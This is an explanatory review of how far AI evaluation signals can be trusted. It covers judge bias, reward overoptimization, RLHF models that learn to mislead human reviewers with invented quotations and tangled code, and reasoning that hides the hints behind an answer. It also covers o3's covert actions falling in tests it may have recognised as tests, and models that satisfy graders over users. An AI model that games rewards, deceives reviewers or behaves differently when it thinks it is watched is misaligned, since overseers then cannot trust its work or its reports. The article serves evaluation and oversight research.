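Suppose A wins 70% of the time and its answers are one standard deviation longer than B's. If φ is 0.5, the correction lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to 0.35, or a win rate of about 59%. This is right only if the extra length was worthless. If half of its effect came from useful content, the win rate should be about 65%, and the correction would have removed credit A deserved for being thorough. The regression can't be used to distinguish these cases because it includes no measure of usefulness. Hou and colleagues try to reduce this problem by also controlling for how much content one answer has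 that the other lacks, but they measure this by comparing wording, which doesn't show whether the content is useful.

Style control on public leaderboards applies the same idea to people's votes. Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models, offers rankings that use regression to control for length and the number of headings, list items and bold phrases. This removes the advantage a model gets from heavy formatting, but it also removes the credit for formatting that users found helpful, as numbered instructions might be. The regression covers only the features someone chose to count, so a developer could switch to one it leaves out, such as a more confident tone.

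*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges of spoken conversations agreed with people when the difference in quality was large or the criteria were explicit, even though the length and order of the responses biased the judges. Correcting for style should therefore matter most when two models are close in quality.

### Rubrics tied to verified outcomes

A rubric is a list of criteria for a judge to apply. Most developers write rubrics by hand, and these may describe the appearance of a good answer better than its results. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, instead fitted a rubric to computer-checked outcomes from agents that handled customer service requests or shopped online. They wanted the judge to notice if, for example, an agent gave a polished confirmation of a booking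 that had failed. They had a language model revise the rubric repeatedly and kept the versions that agreed better with the true outcomes. The judge then applied the final version to new tasks without seeing their outcomes.

On the customer service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failures, down from 17.3% with a generic rubric. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many, but it is a reduction of a third. The whole difference came from three cases. If the two rubrics were equally good, three differing cases would all favour the same rubric one time in four. The method is promising because it bases the judge's verdict on something that polish can't change, but this result is weak evidence that it works.

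A rubric fitted to outcomes may also omit qualities that the outcome check doesn't record. If the check uses only a database, an agent that completes a refund while insulting the customer counts as a success, so fitting a rubric to that database gives no reason to include rudeness. Any errors in the outcome check will also pass into the rubric, including the weak and overly strict tests that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks. And a judge may misapply a good rubric, as did the judge that missed most of the reversed responses.

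### Training a model to please a judge

In the experiments so far, researchers added the surface features deliberately, but training a model against a reward model can produce them unintentionally. The standard objective for such training, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, is

$$\max_{\pi}\ E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

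Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π is the model in training. The second term penalises π for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The KL divergence, D_KL, is the logarithm of the ratio between π's probability of writing an answer and π_ref's, averaged over the answers π writes. It is 0 if the two models are the same, and about 2.3 if π is ten times as likely as π_ref to write each of those answers.

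*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, measured what happens to true quality as this distance grows. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted one curve to best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and another to reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score highly. The true score, relative to where it started, followed

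$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - bd) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

with different values of a and b for each method. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means that the improvement fades sooner.

For best-of-n selection, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at distance d = a/(2b). Beyond the peak, answers that score higher with the reward model are worse on average, and at d = a/b all the improvement is gone. The distance can be calculated from n, because the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n.

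If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Choosing the best of 32 gives d ≈ 1.6 and achieves about 86% of the maximum improvement. With values like these, a developer choosing among a few dozen answers would never see the decline, which is consistent with Gui and colleagues' finding that selection from up to 32 answers rarely backfired.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula can't be exact near the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Neither curve explains why the true score falls instead of levelling off. The theory of heavy-tailed and dependent errors addresses that question.

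The "true" score in these experiments came from a large reward model. Gao and colleagues had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. This made the experiment affordable, because measuring each point on the curves would otherwise have taken an enormous number of human ratings. But the curves only show how far a small reward model departs from the large one, so they miss any difference between the large model's scores and people's. If both models overrate a confident tone, a more confident answer counts as a real improvement. Measuring how such training affects people's judgment would require human raters.

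### Training that makes people approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people review answers that language models gave before and after reinforcement learning. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, which used the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average). Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

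For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The correlation between this reward and reviewers' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

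The reviewers were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. They had 3 minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each Python program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had written an answer. Each task used 250 questions, and nobody saw the same question twice.

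| Training reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Reviewers approved more answers because the wrong ones had become more convincing. After training with the task-specific reward model, their verdicts on the reading task were less accurate than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

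The reviewers were no less careful with the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people don't account for the result.

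Wen and colleagues found that both the original and trained models invented evidence in the reading task. The original model's inventions were often irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were consistent. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a reviewer cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

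In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which led reviewers to rely on their own tests instead of reading the code. The programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the reviewer's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

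To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained further models with the same method, but based the reward on true correctness instead of an imitation of reviewers. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test, then had people review a random 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose far less than under the original reward.

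In the reading comparison, the model trained on correctness got no reward for its arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and reviewers often marked themselves as unsure. The analysis counted "unsure" as not approving the answer, so some of the difference may reflect weak arguments that left reviewers undecided without making them better at recognising mistakes.

A more serious objection is that the reading model may not have seen the passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists the question and the answer options as the model's input, but not the passage. A model that can't see the passage can't look up the answer, so its easiest way to raise the reward is to write a more persuasive argument. With the passage, the model could earn the same reward by reading it, and correctness might rise as well. The evidence on whether the passage was missing is mixed, because the paper also describes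 arguments that quote real fragments of it, and training on correctness somewhat improved the model's answers. But if the passage was missing, the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training.

The programming results don't depend on a missing passage, but the reward was unusually narrow. It came from two easy tests, so the model wasn't rewarded for handling difficult cases, and a developer with the full set of tests would use those instead. The experiment also had only 10 reviewers, and the increase in their error rates was barely significant (p = 0.049).

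The time limits matter too, because a passage of about 5,000 tokens is several times longer than most people can read in three minutes. Reviewers were already wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions before the reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or expertise would have protected them, but they note that the anonymous users whose votes rank models on public leaderboards often spend only about a minute on each comparison.

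## Stated confidence, written reasoning and good behaviour in tests

A reviewer with three minutes to check an answer about a long passage may need help from the model that wrote it. Classifiers attach a probability to each label, chat models can answer "I don't know", and many models write out their reasoning. Developers also publish records of how their models behaved in safety tests.

### Calibration and ranking

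A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean photos with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence, and then does the same with blurred photos.

| Confidence | Clean photos labelled correctly | Blurred photos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
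| 60% | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the clean photos and overconfident by 20 points on the blurred ones, but its more confident answers are still right more often. AUROC, the usual measure of this, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier's AUROC falls only from 0.70 on the clean photos to 0.65 on the blurred ones.

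The harm from lost calibration depends on how people use the confidence scores. Someone who checks the less confident half of the blurred photos by hand will still catch 60 of the 90 errors. Someone who accepts every label with 90% confidence and expects a tenth of them to be wrong will find that nearly a third are. The more confident answers are still more accurate here because blur reduced accuracy equally in both groups. If it had cut the confident group to 40 correct and left the other group at 60, the confident answers would have been less accurate than the others.

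### Confidence when images change

Under distribution shift, the confidence of large image classifiers often remains useful for ranking their predictions by how likely they are to be correct. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) defines confidence as the highest probability a network gives to any label. For one vision transformer, AUROC was 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet photos and averaged 0.854 over 77 altered or unusual test sets. Two other networks averaged 0.853 and 0.832 on those sets. AUROC ignores the level of confidence, so all three could still be badly overconfident.

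Shin and Kim worry about confident errors because many systems accept confident labels automatically. Just before its final step, the vision transformer represents each photo as 768 numbers, which the confidence score reduces to one. Small changes to those numbers along 767 of the 768 possible directions have no effect on confidence. A photo can therefore become quite unlike the training photos without lowering the confidence score.

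Shin and Kim built a detector that measures how unusual a photo's description is for its predicted class, and combined this measure with the classifier's confidence. The combination had an AUROC at least as high as confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons, but the gains were small. Average AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.841 for the weakest of the three networks and by less than 0.001 for the vision transformer. Confidence already contained most of the information this method could provide. Neither signal detects a photo that looks like a typical member of the wrong class.

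Ranking was much less reliable in a system that depended on it to save energy. In a model cascade, a small model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to a larger model that uses more energy. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, set the threshold at 0.7. On clean CIFAR-10 photos, the cascade was 92.2% accurate, compared with 94.1% for the large model alone, and produced about 60% of the large model's emissions.

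Mitra and colleagues scored how well the small model chose which photos to pass to the large one, with 0 for random choices and 1 for ideal ones. The score was 0.686 on clean photos and about 0.35 on noisy ones. The large model could still label many of the noisy photos correctly, but it didn't receive the right ones, and they estimate that the cascade lost about 19 points of accuracy it could have recovered. The exact loss is uncertain because they put the cascade's accuracy under noise at 58% or less, while the small model alone scored 67% at the mildest noise level. Those figures are hard to reconcile with choices that were better than random.

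Severe noise pushed both models below 10% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Better confidence scores would hardly have helped, because the large model was also nearly always wrong.

Gradual damage produced a more misleading failure. When photos deteriorated over 30 frames, accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%, but the cascade's labels changed less often from frame to frame, by as much as 67% for simulated weather on CIFAR-10. The small model also labelled more of the photos itself, passing on between 34% and 39% of them, down from about half. An operator who monitored only label stability would have concluded that the system was working well.

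Mitra and colleagues had trained the small model on clean photos to be confident when right and unsure when wrong. The setting that most strongly encouraged doubt about errors gave the best routing score on clean CIFAR-10, 0.861, but the cascade was only 58.4% accurate. Good confidence scores therefore don't guarantee a good system, even before the data change. Their models were also much smaller than Shin and Kim's, which may help explain why the two studies differ.

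### How often models guess

Chat models rarely attach a probability to an answer. The user mostly sees whether the model answers or admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, uses factual questions to measure how well models make that choice. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

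The denominator includes only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, so a rate of 59% means that it gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest. At that rate, a model that gets 90% of all questions right would be wrong on 5.9% of them, while one that gets 40% right would be wrong on about 35%.

"Guessing" is a convenient but inexact name for this. The rate leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct, and includes false facts that a model has learned and repeats. Models with more knowledge are also left with harder questions, so two models' rates never cover quite the same questions.

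Leading models still differ very widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, at high reasoning effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October.

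The last column of the table shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to an imaginary model with each rate. The calculation assumes the model could answer 60% of the questions correctly and ignores partial answers.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate | Share of answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | 75% |
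| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | 72% |

A model always answers the questions it gets right, so an answer is informative only to the extent that the model declines the other questions. If it answers 4% of those others, an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 25, compared with 1.7 if it answers 59% of them.

Fluency is almost no evidence of accuracy. A sentence with the wrong year has the same grammar as one with the right year, and a language model can produce either from what it has learned about how such sentences are written. The test measures recall, so a product that lets the model look things up could do better.

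A low guessing rate isn't a sign of broad knowledge either. Argon had a guessing rate of 4% but got at most about 48% of all questions right. That limit follows from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Argon was not among the top three, the lowest of which scored 46. The most accurate model when Artificial Analysis listed these results was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% right. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a much higher guessing rate than Argon, was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

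The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Carbon led with 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48. Combined with their guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Carbon is the better choice unless the user can easily check the answers, in which case Opus is better.

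Ordinary benchmarks may be partly responsible for the guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score on such a question is p if it answers and 0 if it refuses, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score for answering becomes p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and guessing is better than refusing only when p is above one half.

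Guessing rates now affect rankings too. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in its overall index and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%. The easiest way for a model to reduce its guessing rate is to refuse every question, which would bring the rate to zero. A model with 60% accuracy and a 59% guessing rate would then gain about 3 points on the index for avoiding wrong answers but lose 6 for accuracy. Refusing only the questions it is unsure about would raise its score, and that is close to what users want.

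The rate can fall without such a loss. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in accuracy. Those figures come from an earlier version of the test, so the later 59% isn't evidence that the rate rose again. Training on published questions doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

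### Testing whether written reasoning is faithful

Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers cannot read those influences directly from a large network, so they add a known one. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The faithfulness score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and its reasoning acknowledges the hint on 50 of them, its score is 25%.

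Some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint. With four options, a model that abandons the right answer at random picks the hinted wrong answer a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using open-ended questions. It also uses only hints that suggest wrong answers, on questions the model gets right without a hint, so that ordinary errors don't count as effects of the hint.

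The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The paper used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a claim that somebody had obtained the answer key without permission. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints it used, and DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 39%.

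In a second experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned the reward. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Later studies have found much higher rates in some conditions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model with public weights. The hint appeared in the private reasoning in 88% of cases, but in the final answer in only 33%. In more than half of all cases it appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5% it appeared only in the answer. A user who sees only the final answer therefore misses most of the available evidence of the hint's influence.

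The 88% and the 25% aren't directly comparable. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint in its reasoning without acknowledging that the hint affected its answer. The wording of the hints may also matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) adapted the six kinds of hint from Chen and colleagues and made some of them more explicit. It warns that the more explicit wording may raise both the share of answers that change and the share of changes that models acknowledge.

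The score also has a weakness as a training target. It covers only cases where the hint changed the model's answer, so a model that credited every hint, including those it had ignored, would score 100%. Evaluators can guard against this by also counting how often models credit hints that didn't change their answers.

### The Silent Judge

The same method works on AI judges, whose explanations developers sometimes read to check that a verdict was fair. *The Silent Judge* gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had a label about its author or date. The experimenters then swapped the labels within each pair and asked for a new verdict.

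When judging pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time if it was labelled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, and 42% of the time if the labels were swapped. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, compared with 44% when those labels were swapped. In their explanations, both models cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned the labels.

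The paper describes these differences as the proportion of verdicts that flipped, but each is one selection rate minus the other. A 30-point difference means that at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and possibly more if some moved in the opposite direction. With only 100 pairs, the smallest differences, of 3 or 4 points, could easily be due to chance.

It is striking that the judges never mentioned the labels, but their instructions partly explain this. For the everyday questions, they were told to consider correctness and clarity, and to give a verdict followed by a brief reason. A judge that followed these instructions would have written its explanation after choosing, and nothing prompted it to discuss anything else. This is a weaker test of reasoning than the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the models reasoned before answering, but it is still a fair test of the explanations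 that developers often get from AI judges.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be informative

One reply to these results is that written reasoning can leave things out and still be useful evidence. Suppose a hint changes 20% of a model's answers, and the written reasoning attributes the answer to the hint in 25% of those cases and, wrongly, in 1% of the others. Such an attribution raises the probability that the hint changed the answer from 20% to 86%, but its absence is very weak evidence, lowering the probability only to 16%. If the reasoning attributed 88% of the changed answers to the hint, the absence of an attribution would lower the probability to 3%.

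METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that hints may also be an unusually hard case, because a model can follow one without working anything out. When using a hint required several steps of working, models almost always wrote them down. On this view, written reasoning is a better marker for long calculations or plans than for a simple bias in favour of an expert's opinion.

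There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning that called for leaving an expected item, such as Einstein, out of the answer. The reasons given ranged from mild to outrageous, including a declared hatred of humans. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models' later explanations tended to omit this. An honest-looking explanation given afterwards is therefore weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer than the reasoning itself.

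Chen and colleagues similarly consider reading a model's reasoning a promising way to notice bad behaviour, but not enough to rule it out. For a buyer, a worrying passage therefore deserves investigation, but reasoning with no worrying passages is much weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears, especially when the model could misbehave without reasoning through it first.

### Good conduct in safety assessments

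In a safety assessment, evaluators place a model in situations where it could deceive someone, break a rule or misuse its access, and record what it does. Developers cite good results as evidence that the model will behave well in use.

Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence, partly for statistical reasons. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of bad behaviour is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 incidents in a million uses. This calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use.

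Good behaviour in tests may not predict good behaviour in real use if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the situations it believes are tests and 10% of those it believes are real, and it recognises 80% of tests. Testers would measure a rate of 2.8%, but the rate in real use would be 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

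*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that after OpenAI's o3 model was trained to consider rules against covert actions before acting, its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's reasoning often referred to being tested, and experiments indicated that believing it was being tested made covert actions less likely. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that recognising tests accounted for some of the improvement.

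People disagree about how much assessments can show after findings like this. Those who rely on them can point out that models still fail many, so recognition doesn't hide everything, and that a fall from 13% to 0.4% is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. Sceptics answer that an untrustworthy model that recognises a test would pass it just as a trustworthy one would, so a pass doesn't distinguish them. Who is right depends on how much models' behaviour differs between tests they recognise and tests they don't. Evaluators can partly estimate this by comparing runs where the reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the results on hints suggest that this happens.

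Bad behaviour in a test is usually more informative than good behaviour, because it shows that the model will misbehave in at least one situation. But a model that detects an artificial scenario might respond as if it were fiction and do something it wouldn't do for a real user.

User reports can conflict with the impression that graded tests give. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi calls GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This judgment is based on one commentator's experience and other users' reactions, with no controlled comparison, so it doesn't establish how often Astra behaves badly. But it describes what a user would notice if a model had learned to satisfy graders more reliably than the people it works for.

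## What happens to markers when AI work is put to use

Field evidence comes from AI work in actual use, such as reports that a model satisfies graders more reliably than it satisfies its users. The people who judge such work have to maintain the code, publish the paper or pay the worker, so they have reasons to look for faults that no test designer thought of. The main weakness of field evidence is that AI use isn't randomly assigned. If papers written with AI do worse in peer review, the AI may be responsible, or hurried authors may be more likely to use it.

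### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, reviewed 296 AI patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025, wrote the patches. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them, and METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were too strict.

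The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. A rejection therefore does not prove that a patch is bad, since maintainers have different tastes and a project's standards can change. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned details.

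To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. Across the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Those two gaps imply the following averages:

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
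|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches | 58% | 23% |
| AI patches as a share of the human result | 58% | 33% |

On these averages, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR's summary says maintainers would reject roughly half of passing patches even after the adjustment, which rounds up from about 42%.

The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. Using the ends of that interval instead of 68% would put the adjusted gap at about 16 or 29 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and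 made the models look worse.

Maintainers may also make the opposite error and accept bad patches. Dividing by 68% corrects only for good patches that they reject. If they accepted 10% of the patches that deserved rejection, about 51% of passing AI patches would be acceptable, not 58%.

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that it produced more passing patches that didn't fix the problem. Claude 4 Opus mostly replaced patches that failed the tests with patches that passed but were badly written, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than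 the Claude models'.

A buyer who only needs working code might not care about style, so it helps that METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar, counting a patch as good if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

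METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that were too strict, which makes this assumption doubtful. But when METR had maintainers check failed patches, they found a wrongly rejected patch in only one of 27 tasks. OpenAI had audited only tasks that a model struggled with, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

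The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

METR stresses that the results do not show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The review was also less realistic because the decisions were hypothetical and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. All five models are more than a year old, so the figures shouldn't be applied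 to current ones.

### Do newer models write better patches?

If test scores were a good marker of code quality, models with higher scores should also write cleaner code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of two developers on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, each solved 133 tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108 and DeepSeek R1 solved 79.

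A newer model might solve different kinds of task, so the main comparison used only tasks that both the older and newer models had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek. Sun and colleagues inspected the code without running it, using CodeQL to look for known types of fault, including security problems, and CodeScene to rate how easy the code is to maintain. They found no significant difference between older and newer models with either tool. The newer models' patches used slightly more memory, by about 2% for Claude and 0.2% for DeepSeek.

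This is not evidence that quality stayed the same. CodeQL gave both Claude models the same result on 66 of the 71 tasks. Even if the newer model had done better on all five remaining tasks, the p-value would have been about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also excludes the tasks that only the newer model solved, which account for its higher score.

The two programs may also measure quality poorly. CodeQL reported that 50.5% of the projects' own solutions left more faults than they removed, compared with 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches. Such a large advantage for the models is hard to reconcile with METR's results. Moving code can make CodeQL report an old fault as a new one, so Sun and colleagues treat its counts as changes in a report, not direct evidence of better or worse code. The maintainers in METR's study did see code quality improve between two versions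 of Claude, so these tools may miss an improvement that matters to reviewers.

### Complex writing in scientific papers

Readers of scientific papers have often treated sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is still a reliable sign when AI helps with the writing. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover mathematics, physics, computer science, biology, social science and law.

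To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then measured word frequencies in the human originals and the AI versions. They flagged later abstracts whose word frequencies were close enough to those of the AI versions.

They measured complexity by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is

$$F = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

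An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 34 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where lower scores mean more complex writing. With 30 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word, it scores about 7. A language model can make that change in seconds without changing the research.

As a measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues recorded whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three archives, papers with no sign of AI use were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. AI-assisted papers were less likely to be published if their writing was more complex, and their writing was more complex on average.

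A reader who can't tell human-written papers from AI-assisted ones may learn nothing from a paper's complexity, even though complexity is informative within each group. Suppose journals publish 60% of complex human-written papers, 40% of complex AI-assisted papers and 50% of plain papers of either kind. If half of the complex papers are AI-assisted, journals publish 50% of complex papers overall, the same share as for plain papers.

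Publication is a rough measure of quality, and a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to get published by June. Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for field and month of posting. They also repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference that releases reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. They found the same pattern using the reviewers' scores, which don't depend on how long a journal takes. Publication delays are therefore an unlikely explanation, though the way a paper is written can also affect reviewers' scores.

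However, AI use was not randomly assigned, and the detection method may have contributed to the reversal. It misses authors who heavily edit AI text, so the flagged group contains mostly people who left the model's wording in place. Within that group, very complex prose may mean that an author relied on AI for more of the text or checked it less. The complexity would then be a sign of carelessness, even if AI had not made the research any worse. Kusumegi and colleagues say their findings confirm that complex AI writing often disguises weak research, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that complexity no longer has the same meaning in papers with detectable AI text.

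The marker is also losing value while reviewers have more to read. After researchers started using AI, they posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar non-users, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may respond by relying more on an author's reputation or university, which would disadvantage some of the people who gain most from help with English.

A larger study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), found little change in science as a whole. It examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022 and 199 became less frequent. But the variety of words within papers showed no significant break in trend in any of the five fields studied, and papers continued their pre-2022 trend toward more technical terms and more standard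 sections.

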